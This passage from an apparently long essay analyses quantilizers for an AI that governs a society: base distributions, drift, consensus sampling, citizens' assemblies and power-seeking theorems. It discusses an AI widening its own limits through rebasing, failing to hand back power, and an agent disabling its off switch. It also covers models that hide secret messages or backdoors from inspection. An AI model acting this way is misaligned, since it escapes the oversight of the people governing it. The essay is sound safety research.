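If the score stays the same throughout, the ceiling is easy to reach. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so five rebasings leave only the top 1/100,000 of the original distribution. The AI reaches q = 0.00001 by repeatedly using q = 0.1, even if its operators would never have agreed to the smaller value. Operators who checked each year would always find the tenfold limit intact, as they would over a long run of decisions. But rebasing also removes the limit on single policies, which repetition alone leaves in place.

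Designers could rebase partially, keeping most of the weight on the original distribution. Let w be the weight on the AI's recent policies and r the largest ratio of the current base distribution to the original. After the next update, the largest ratio is at most

(1 − w) + w × r/q

With w = 0.05 and q = 0.1, this limit levels off at 1.9 however many times the designers update, and no policy the AI picks can be more than 19 times as likely as it was originally. If w is larger than q, the limit grows without bound with repeated updates. The drawback of the safe setting is that 95% of the distribution still dates from when the AI started setting policy, so after thirty years most of it would be about problems that the society no longer has.

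### When human governments learn from the AI

If designers refresh a forecast of what the society would do without the AI, the new data on what people want and what human officials would do would come from a society that the AI has been governing. Officials would copy the AI's drafts, schools would teach its methods, and voters would judge proposals against what they were used to. After ten years, the forecast would largely describe what the society had learned from the AI.

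This amounts to rebasing, though nobody decided to do it. Suppose that each year officials take 5% of their habits from the AI and keep 95% of their own, and the designers then update the forecast. At q = 0.1, a policy that the AI favours can become 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times as common among human officials each year. It can be 41 times as common after ten years as before the AI arrived, and about 1,700 times as common after twenty. The forecast doesn't return to the original distribution, because the officials' own habits drift from year to year.

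Nobody could measure the drift directly, because the society without the AI no longer exists. Before the handover, designers can check a forecast of what the government would do without the AI against what it then does, but afterwards they can't. They could leave some provinces or areas of policy entirely to people as a continuing check on the forecast, though news from the other provinces could still influence people there. A neighbouring country without a governing AI would be a better comparison, if one existed and did not start copying the AI's policies.

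The AI's score can add to the drift. Civil-service training and school curricula are policies, and they shape the officials whose behaviour will supply future forecasts. If the score counts results decades ahead, a curriculum that makes future officials more likely to propose high-scoring policies will itself score well. Ranking policies by long-run score is enough to produce this effect, even if the AI does not intend to widen its own limits.

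Freezing the original forecast prevents the AI from contaminating it, but a forecast made in 2026 of the laws of 2060 would be so vague that it gave some probability to nearly anything. Designers would have to choose between a distribution that is precise but out of date, one that is current but shaped by the AI, and one that avoids both problems but rules out very little.

### Entrenching the present

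A base distribution tied to the present could also make present institutions last much longer than they otherwise would. In *Better Futures*, an essay series for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that persistent path dependence, in which early choices keep shaping the very long run, is likely to arrive soon. The mechanisms he examines involve either greater control over the future or less disruption.

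Human institutions change partly because rulers die, rivals invade and economies collapse. West Germany and Japan, for example, got their democratic constitutions after military defeat. An AI that governs competently would prevent many of these disruptions, and with them many of the occasions on which societies have replaced bad institutions. A society protected from such shocks needs some other way to make large changes.

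The quantilizer's cap does not guard against this, because it limits how much more likely a policy can become but not how much less likely. Suppose a society has a 1% chance each year of rewriting its constitution, and so about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a century. If the score penalizes the short-run disorder that a rewrite causes, rewriting will rank near the bottom. A quantilizer with q = 0.9, which hardly optimizes at all, discards the lowest-scoring tenth of policies every year. This cuts the chance of a rewrite over the century to zero, and an observer would see only a long run of stable government.

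MacAskill thinks this kind of loss could be larger than the loss from catastrophe. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and if it survives, its future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add 2% of the value of the best future (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. He says these figures are close to his own views, though he is less sure how much anyone can do to improve the future if humanity survives. If these figures are right, a governing AI that kept society safe but largely unchanged would give up most of the possible gain.

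His argument does not favour a bolder base distribution, because he thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He also thinks committing today to a particular vision would be a great mistake. He prefers to aim for "viatopia", a condition from which a society can steer itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Present-day democracies have some of these features, mainly the variety of moral views, which is a reason to keep the base distribution near them for a while. They do much less well on existential risk and careful reflection.

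MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways of keeping options open. A governing AI's mandate and base distribution could both lapse after, say, ten years unless people renew them. The lapse would have to be outside the set of policies the AI ranks, because extending the mandate could easily score well. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent could disable an off switch that might stop it before it reached its goal, and some side-effect penalties that used the inaction baseline failed to prevent this.

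## Combining, filtering and approving base distributions

The historical record contains disasters that governments have inflicted. A model that imitates governments can propose new disasters, and a forecast of the status quo contains few disasters but also few improvements. Designers might hope to do better by combining these three base distributions. A hypothetical drought illustrates the effects of different combinations.

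### A drought decision

A region's reservoirs are nearly empty, and its governing AI has five options:

- **A** keeps the current rules.
- **B** raises the price of water and compensates the people who lose most.
- **C** rations water.
- **D** moves the inhabitants of the driest valleys elsewhere by force.
- **E** hands every pump and valve to an automatic system that no country has tried.

The proxy score runs from 0 to 10 and counts the water saved and the money spent. The last two columns of the table combine the three sources. The equal mixture averages the three probabilities for each option. The other method takes the lowest of the three and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

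| Option | Score | History | Imitation | Status quo forecast | Equal mixture | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Current rules | 2 | 40% | 45% | 85% | 56.7% | 72.7% |
| B. Compensated price reform | 7 | 15% | 25% | 10% | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| C. Rationing | 4 | 35% | 27% | 5% | 22.3% | 9.1% |
| D. Forced relocation | 9 | 10% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| E. Untried system | 10 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

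Suppose relocation and the untried system are both disasters, for reasons the score leaves out. With q = 0.1, the AI draws from the top-scoring 10% of the base probability. Under the historical distribution, relocation alone fills that 10%, so the AI is certain to choose it. Under the imitation distribution, the 10% consists of 1 percentage point of the untried system, 2 of relocation and 7 of price reform, so the chance of disaster is 30%. The status quo forecast contains neither disaster, and price reform fills the 10%.

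If the rivers have dried up for good, the first four options leave the cities without water, and only the untried system works.

| Base distribution | Chance of disaster, if D and E are disasters | Chance of success, if only E works |
|---|---|---|
| History | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation | 30% | 10% |
| Status quo forecast | 0% | 0% |
| Equal mixture | 43% | 3% |
| Lowest, rescaled | 0% | 0% |

The AI can choose the untried system only under imitation or the mixture. If q were lowered to 0.01, it would choose that system every time under imitation and a third of the time under the mixture. That would be ruinous if the system were a disaster, and designers can't tell from the scores and probabilities whether it is, because these are the same in both droughts.

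### Mixtures and minimums

The results for the mixture follow from a general rule. If U is the set of disastrous options and source i has weight wᵢ, the mixture's disaster rate is

w₁p₁(U) + w₂p₂(U) + w₃p₃(U)

The combined distribution's disaster rate is the weighted average of the sources' rates. Here those are 10%, 3% and 0%, which average to 4.3%. Quantilizing at q = 0.1 can multiply the combined rate by ten, and it does so here because the disasters score highest.

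Mixing in a safe source therefore only dilutes a dangerous one. To reduce the contribution of history's 10% to one in a million, designers would have to give history a weight of one in 100,000, at which point it would add almost nothing useful. A mixture rules out an option only if every source with nonzero weight gives it zero probability.

Quantilizing a mixture of the sources can be more dangerous than choosing one source at random and quantilizing within it. At q = 0.05, the chance of disaster is 100% with history, 60% with imitation and 0% with the forecast, so choosing a source at random gives an average of 53%. Quantilizing the mixture gives 87%. When the AI draws from history alone, relocation can fill at most the 5% that is kept. In the mixture, history's relocation probability above 5% displaces safe options from the forecast. Under both methods, an option's probability can't exceed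 1/q times its probability in the mixture.

The minimum works the other way, because a single source with a zero is enough to rule an option out. Let Z be the sum of the lowest probabilities before rescaling, which is 0.55 in the drought. Rescaling divides each of them by Z, so a quantilizer that uses the result obeys

P(a) ≤ (lowest probability of a in any source) / (Z × q)

When the sources largely agree, Z is close to 1 and the AI nearly satisfies the usual cap against all of them at once. When they disagree, rescaling can make a disastrous policy certain. Suppose one region's record is 99% canals and 1% forced relocation, and another's is 99% wells and 1% forced relocation. Relocation is the only option that appears in both, so rescaling raises its probability from 1% to 100%.

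The remedy is to leave the lowest probabilities as they are. Relocation then keeps its 1%, and the AI makes no choice the other 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues proposed this rule for their cautious imitator, which would ask for help in those cases.

### Consensus sampling

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) developed a method that covers both the mixture and the minimum. They designed it for several AI models, some of which might be malicious in ways that nobody can detect by examining their output, such as by hiding a secret message in a picture or a security flaw in a long program. The method compares the probabilities that the models give an output instead of inspecting the output itself, so it applies to any set of distributions whose probabilities one can calculate.

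Designers choose s, the number of sources they assume are safe, without needing to know which ones. The method then works as follows.

1. Pick a source at random and draw an option from it.
2. Look up the probability that each source gives to this option. Divide the average of the s smallest by the average of all of them.
3. Accept the option with a probability equal to that ratio.
4. If the option fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

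An option that has high probability under only one source has a low ratio and is usually rejected. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest sources, regardless of the other sources. This holds for every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one.

With one round and s = 1, the method picks each option with the lowest probability that any source gives it, and otherwise abstains. When s equals the number of sources, it never abstains and is the plain mixture. For values of s in between, an option is excluded only if at least s sources give it zero probability. The table below gives the results for the drought, assuming that a quantilizer then ranks the options the method accepts, a step that is not part of the original proposal.

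| Sources assumed safe (s) | Chance of abstaining in one round | Chance of disaster at q = 0.1, if D and E are disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 2 | 28% | 14% |
| 3 | 0% | 43% |

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. A plain mixture picks that source a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned a picture from that source, and it abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four. The test was small, so the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The hostile source was also an easy case, since it put all its probability on its own picture.

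Kalai and colleagues accept that the method may discard the best answer. They point out that a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their example is a random number generator that the American standards agency approved and that turned out to contain a back door for the National Security Agency. Similarly, the untried irrigation system scores highest but has the support of only one source, and the method cannot show whether it is an excellent proposal or a disastrous one that looks good.

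The guarantee also depends on at least s sources being safe, an assumption that Kalai and colleagues call "neither trivial nor inherently justified". It is especially doubtful for the three sources of policy, because the imitator learns from the record and the forecast extends the latest part of it. If all three treat some grave harm as normal, as records from 1850 would have treated slavery, no test of agreement will catch it. The harms that a government is most likely to cause build up over many interactions or fall unequally on different groups, and Kalai and colleagues also say that a set of unsafe outputs can't represent such harms.

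Safe sources may also overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer. Suppose one source always uses the standard wording for each clause of a water law, and another uses it 90% of the time. They overlap by 90% on a single clause but by only one part in 38,000 on a law of 100 clauses, so the method would almost always abstain. Sources can agree more easily on a short question, such as which of five responses to a drought to choose. But then someone else has to write the 100 clauses, and whether price reform is humane or cruel could depend on a clause about who gets compensation.

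### What happens when the AI abstains

When an AI that sets policy abstains, the existing rules stay in force, whereas a chatbot that abstains leaves its user without an answer. If the AI in the drought example uses one round with s = 1, it picks the current rules 40% of the time, price reform 10% and rationing 5%, and abstains the other 45%. Since abstaining keeps the current rules, they end up with 85%. These are exactly the probabilities in the status quo forecast, so the other two sources have no effect on the outcome. This happens because the forecast gives every change the lowest probability of the three sources, as one would expect of a forecast of the status quo.

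Constitutions differ on what happens when a government fails to decide. If the Spanish parliament does not pass a budget, the old one continues automatically, and the budget for 2023 was still in force in 2025. When the United States Congress fails to fund federal agencies, much of their work stops, as it did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. Designers would have to choose such a rule for every area of policy. In a drought or an epidemic, continuing the old policy or stopping work could do as much harm as a bad decision.

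Frequent abstention also gives great power to whoever controls a source. Kalai and colleagues note that with s = 1 an adversary can force the method to abstain. In the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, one deputy's objection could similarly end a session and cancel everything it had passed. During Augustus III's reign (1733–1763), only one session passed any laws.

An adversary could also target particular policies. If a farming lobby got one source to give price reform zero probability, the rescaled minimum would contain only the current rules and rationing, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose rationing.

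*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being weak when unsafe models collude. It proposes a version that always answers. This version records the options that fail and, after R failed rounds, returns one of those that came closest to passing. In the reported experiments, it was safer and more useful than the original method and about as fast.

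However, the safety bound includes both the risk from the ordinary rounds and the chance of reaching the final step multiplied by the chance that this step gives an unsafe answer. The second part is small only if the final step is rare. If the sources overlap so little that each round succeeds 5% of the time, three rounds all fail 86% of the time, and there is almost no guarantee. With a single round, the method returns the option it has just rejected, which is the same as drawing from the mixture. A forced answer is therefore least trustworthy when the sources disagree, which is also when a government under pressure to act would most want one.

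### Removing known disasters

Instead of combining sources, designers could delete the policies they know to be terrible. In the drought, they have good reason to delete forced relocation. The historical distribution then becomes safe at q = 0.1, because price reform fills the top tenth. But imitation still has a 10% chance of choosing the untried system, which nobody has seen fail.

A filter has to be very thorough to help much. If one policy in 1,000 is catastrophic, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves about one in 10,000, and getting down to one in a million requires catching 99.9%. The catastrophic policies it misses are likely to look harmless, and they may also score well, since a visible flaw would probably have lowered their scores.

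The policies to delete are also hard to describe. A rule against moving people by force would not catch a plan that cuts off the valleys' water and then offers free transport to the coast. A broader rule against any policy that empties a valley would catch it, but would also stop the government evacuating people below a failing dam. Widening the filter removes some good options along with the bad ones, so designers have to decide how many good options they would give up to avoid one disaster.

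Reviewers could save effort by examining only the 100 or so drafts that the AI keeps after ranking, which is feasible for an important decision. But the AI ranks drafts using a score with unknown gaps, so flaws that the score doesn't penalize and the reviewers miss are more common among these drafts than in an ordinary sample.

### Asking people to approve a distribution

Designers might ask a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to study a question and recommend an answer, to approve the base distribution. No such assembly has approved a probability distribution over policies, so the evidence comes from assemblies that considered more ordinary questions.

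Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen at random, spent five weekends on abortion and in 2017 voted by 64% to allow it without restriction as to reasons. The next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. This suggests that a small group can anticipate what a whole country will accept, even on a bitterly disputed moral question.

Other bodies have been less representative of the public once they finished their work. In 2004, British Columbia's assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 58% of voters supported it, short of the required 60%, and only 39% did in a second referendum in 2009. In Chile, an elected convention passed every article of a draft constitution by a two-thirds majority, but 62% of voters rejected the draft in 2022. Members who have studied a question for months no longer think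 like people who haven't, and it isn't obvious which group should approve the distribution.

The way a group discusses a question also affects its answer. In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other issues with people from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. In a 2019 experiment called America in One Room, 523 voters from across the country discussed policy with balanced briefings and trained moderators, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most sharply. If the governing AI writes the briefings and picks the moderators, it could strongly influence which distribution the assembly approves.

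People are also poor at judging small probabilities, which matter most in a base distribution. In a 1999 review of safety surveys, James Hammitt and John Graham found that people's willingness to pay for a reduction in risk rises much less than proportionally with the size of the reduction. An assembly might therefore see little difference between a disaster rate of one in 10,000 and one in a million, although at q = 0.01 the first caps the AI's chance of disaster at 1% and the second at 0.01%.

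It would be easier to show the members sample policies and ask whether they could accept each one. If they accept all of 300 random drafts, designers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the drafts in the distribution are unacceptable to them. At q = 0.1, the AI could still choose an unacceptable policy up to 10% of the time. Designers could do better by drawing 3,000 drafts and showing members the 300 with the highest scores. If the members accept all of these, the AI's chance of choosing an unacceptable policy is at most about 1%, with the same confidence. The members would have to repeat the exercise whenever the score changed, and they can reject only what they recognize as unacceptable.

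A majority vote wastes much of what such a group could contribute. Suppose a policy has a subtle flaw, and each of 100 members has an independent 5% chance of noticing it. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them does, but a majority almost certainly won't. Allowing any three members to send a policy back for investigation would catch the flaw 88% of the time, but it would also let any three stubborn members delay any policy.

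People could instead approve each important decision separately. If the governing AI made 100 major decisions a year and a different assembly of 100 citizens considered each one, the country would need 10,000 assembly members a year, which is feasible even with a population of five million. Assemblies could not feasibly review the thousands of smaller regulations that a modern state issues each year, so the AI would have to rely on the approved base distribution for those.

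### The values behind the distribution

Designers use a quantilizer because they don't trust themselves to write down the right goal. But someone still has to choose the sources, the unit of action, q and the people who approve the result, and each of these choices is a judgment about what matters. In the drought example, switching from history to the status quo forecast changes the chance of forced relocation from 100% to 0%, even though the score is the same. An official who wanted to relocate the valleys could push for that outcome by arguing for history and q = 0.1, without changing the score.

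The choices of q and of what to count are no more neutral. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the chance of relocation under the historical distribution, because price reform fills half of the larger top fraction. Suppose that counting people instead of states doubles relocation's share to 20%, because populous empires carried out most of the relocations. The chance is then 100% again, with q still at 0.2. On this view, the error that designers feared in the goal is now in the distribution, where fewer people will look for it.

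The best reply is that an error in the distribution has limited effects, whereas an error in a maximizer's goal has no such limit. Suppose the designers' distribution gives every option at most r times the probability that an ideal one would. Then the AI is at most r/q times as likely to choose any given option as a random draw from the ideal distribution. If designers think that one policy in 10,000 is catastrophic and the truth is one in 1,000, the ceiling on the chance of a catastrophic choice at q = 0.1 rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

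People may also find it easier to agree on a distribution than on a goal. Sunstein describes how judges with different theories of justice often reach the same verdict in a particular case. Similarly, a libertarian and a socialist who could never agree on a formula for a good society might each tolerate both compensated price reform and rationing.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, it limits only the errors that come from giving an option too much probability. In the drought where only the untried system works, wrongly excluding that system would leave a region without water. Second, a quantilizer needs a score as well as a distribution, so designers can get both wrong at once.

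### Do quantilizers seek power?

Some critics object to the random choice itself. Quantilizing is safe only if dangerous policies are rare among those that score well, and there is a general argument that they may not be.

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that most goals favour gaining power and avoiding shutdown. Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the agent most values a piece of fruit, so it stays alive. Swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns each order that favours death into two that favour survival. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, because a living player has more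 outcomes available, and the same reasoning applies to gaining power and avoiding shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the argument also holds for agents that don't maximize, including quantilizers, agents that pick at random among the good-enough outcomes, and even agents that seek the worst outcome. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another. Among the reshuffled versions of any goal, the number that make a quantilizer favour the larger set is at least n times the number that make it favour the smaller.

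Suppose a governing AI has 100 possible futures. It must stay in control to reach 99 of them, and in the other it hands power back. A quantilizer that gives every future equal weight and uses q = 0.01 picks the one with the highest score. If every future has a different score, the AI hands power back under only 1% of the goals made by reshuffling those scores among the futures.

The result for quantilizers depends on three assumptions:

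- The base distribution is uniform, with the same probability for every outcome.
- "Most goals" means most reshufflings of a goal. People who write a goal for an AI don't pick one of these at random, and they would probably avoid many of the worst.
- The agent chooses among final outcomes and can bring them about. Pressing random buttons in Pac-Man soon ends the game, but choosing a random final outcome and then steering towards it usually means staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

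The theorem assumes a uniform distribution, but a good base distribution would not be uniform. Suppose the 99 futures in which the AI keeps control have a combined probability of one in 10,000. At q = 0.01, the AI chooses one of them at most 1% of the time, however highly they score. The theorem is a good reason not to weight all possible policies equally, but much weaker evidence against quantilizers that draw from human conduct. It would be stronger evidence if human conduct were itself a poor guide. Rulers who extend their own terms are not rare, and if 5% of governments in the record did so, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could do it every time.

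In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind show anything catastrophic. He separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue power, and the strongest is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise be unwilling to sacrifice its other goals for power.

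He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that modern systems capture more of what people want than a bare formula does. It is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, since the system gives up nothing by answering a question correctly.

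Thorstad's objection has less force against a governing AI, which doesn't need to seize power because its designers have already put it in charge. The danger is that it would fail to give up that power, and ordinary governments with many goals and normal scruples have often failed to do so.

### Explicit safety criteria

The critics propose choosing among good-enough policies on the basis of safety instead of at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops one such criterion, attainable utility preservation. At each step, the agent loses points if its action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well it could achieve a set of goals other than its main task. If one of those goals is keeping the floor clean, the penalty discourages a factory robot from spilling paint, even though nobody told it to avoid spills.

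Turner found that the method produced cautious behaviour even when the other goals were random, in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live and die by simple rules. He does not claim that the method reliably stops an AI from seeking power.

The method needs no base distribution, so it avoids the problems of building one. But it has a different problem when applied to a society, because the penalty measures only what the agent can still do, not what everyone else can do. If a superintelligent AI moved the people out of a valley, it might still be able to achieve nearly all of its other goals, including rebuilding the villages later. The penalty could therefore be small even though the villagers had lost everything. Designers could measure the villagers' abilities instead, but they would have to decide whose abilities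 count and how much.

SatisfIA, a research project, goes further and designs agents that do not maximize at all. Each agent has an "aspiration", such as making the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. In one example, an agent that aims to get five apples on average can buy them only in packs of three, so it could buy two packs two-thirds of the time and one pack otherwise. In a longer task, the agent works out the highest and lowest totals it could still reach from each situation and adjusts its target as events unfold. The agent provably meets its aspiration in expectation if the target is achievable and its model of the world is correct.

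Many policies can meet the same aspiration. Suppose the AI in the drought has to achieve an average score of 7. Price reform scores exactly 7. Tossing a coin between rationing and the untried system also averages 7, as does forcibly relocating the valleys with a probability of 5/7 and otherwise keeping the current rules. SatisfIA gives the example of an AI told to restore the planet's average temperature, which could meet its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore uses further criteria to choose among qualifying policies, such as how much they change the world, how novel they are and how much power they give the agent to alter things drastically. One simple criterion is to prefer actions whose expected results are close to the target, which would select price reform.

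SatisfIA also argues that quantilizing over complete policies soon becomes impractical, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. With ten options a year, there are 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-year programmes. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to scan them all, but less so for one that draws 1,000 from a base distribution and ranks those. Kosoy's work on quantilal control also avoids scanning every policy, at least when there are few enough situations to list.

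The guarantee, like any other that concerns only the score, does not rule out harm that the score does not count. An AI could achieve an average score of exactly 7 and still do terrible harm of this kind, so all the protection against it comes from the extra criteria. Some of those criteria require the same choices as a base distribution. Designers need a record of what is ordinary to judge whether a policy is novel, and a baseline to judge how much it changes the world. The trade-off in the drought also remains. A strong penalty on novelty steers the AI away from the untried system, which is fatal if only that system works. An aspiration of 10 forces the AI to choose the untried system, so raising the target makes the AI bolder in much the same way as lowering q.
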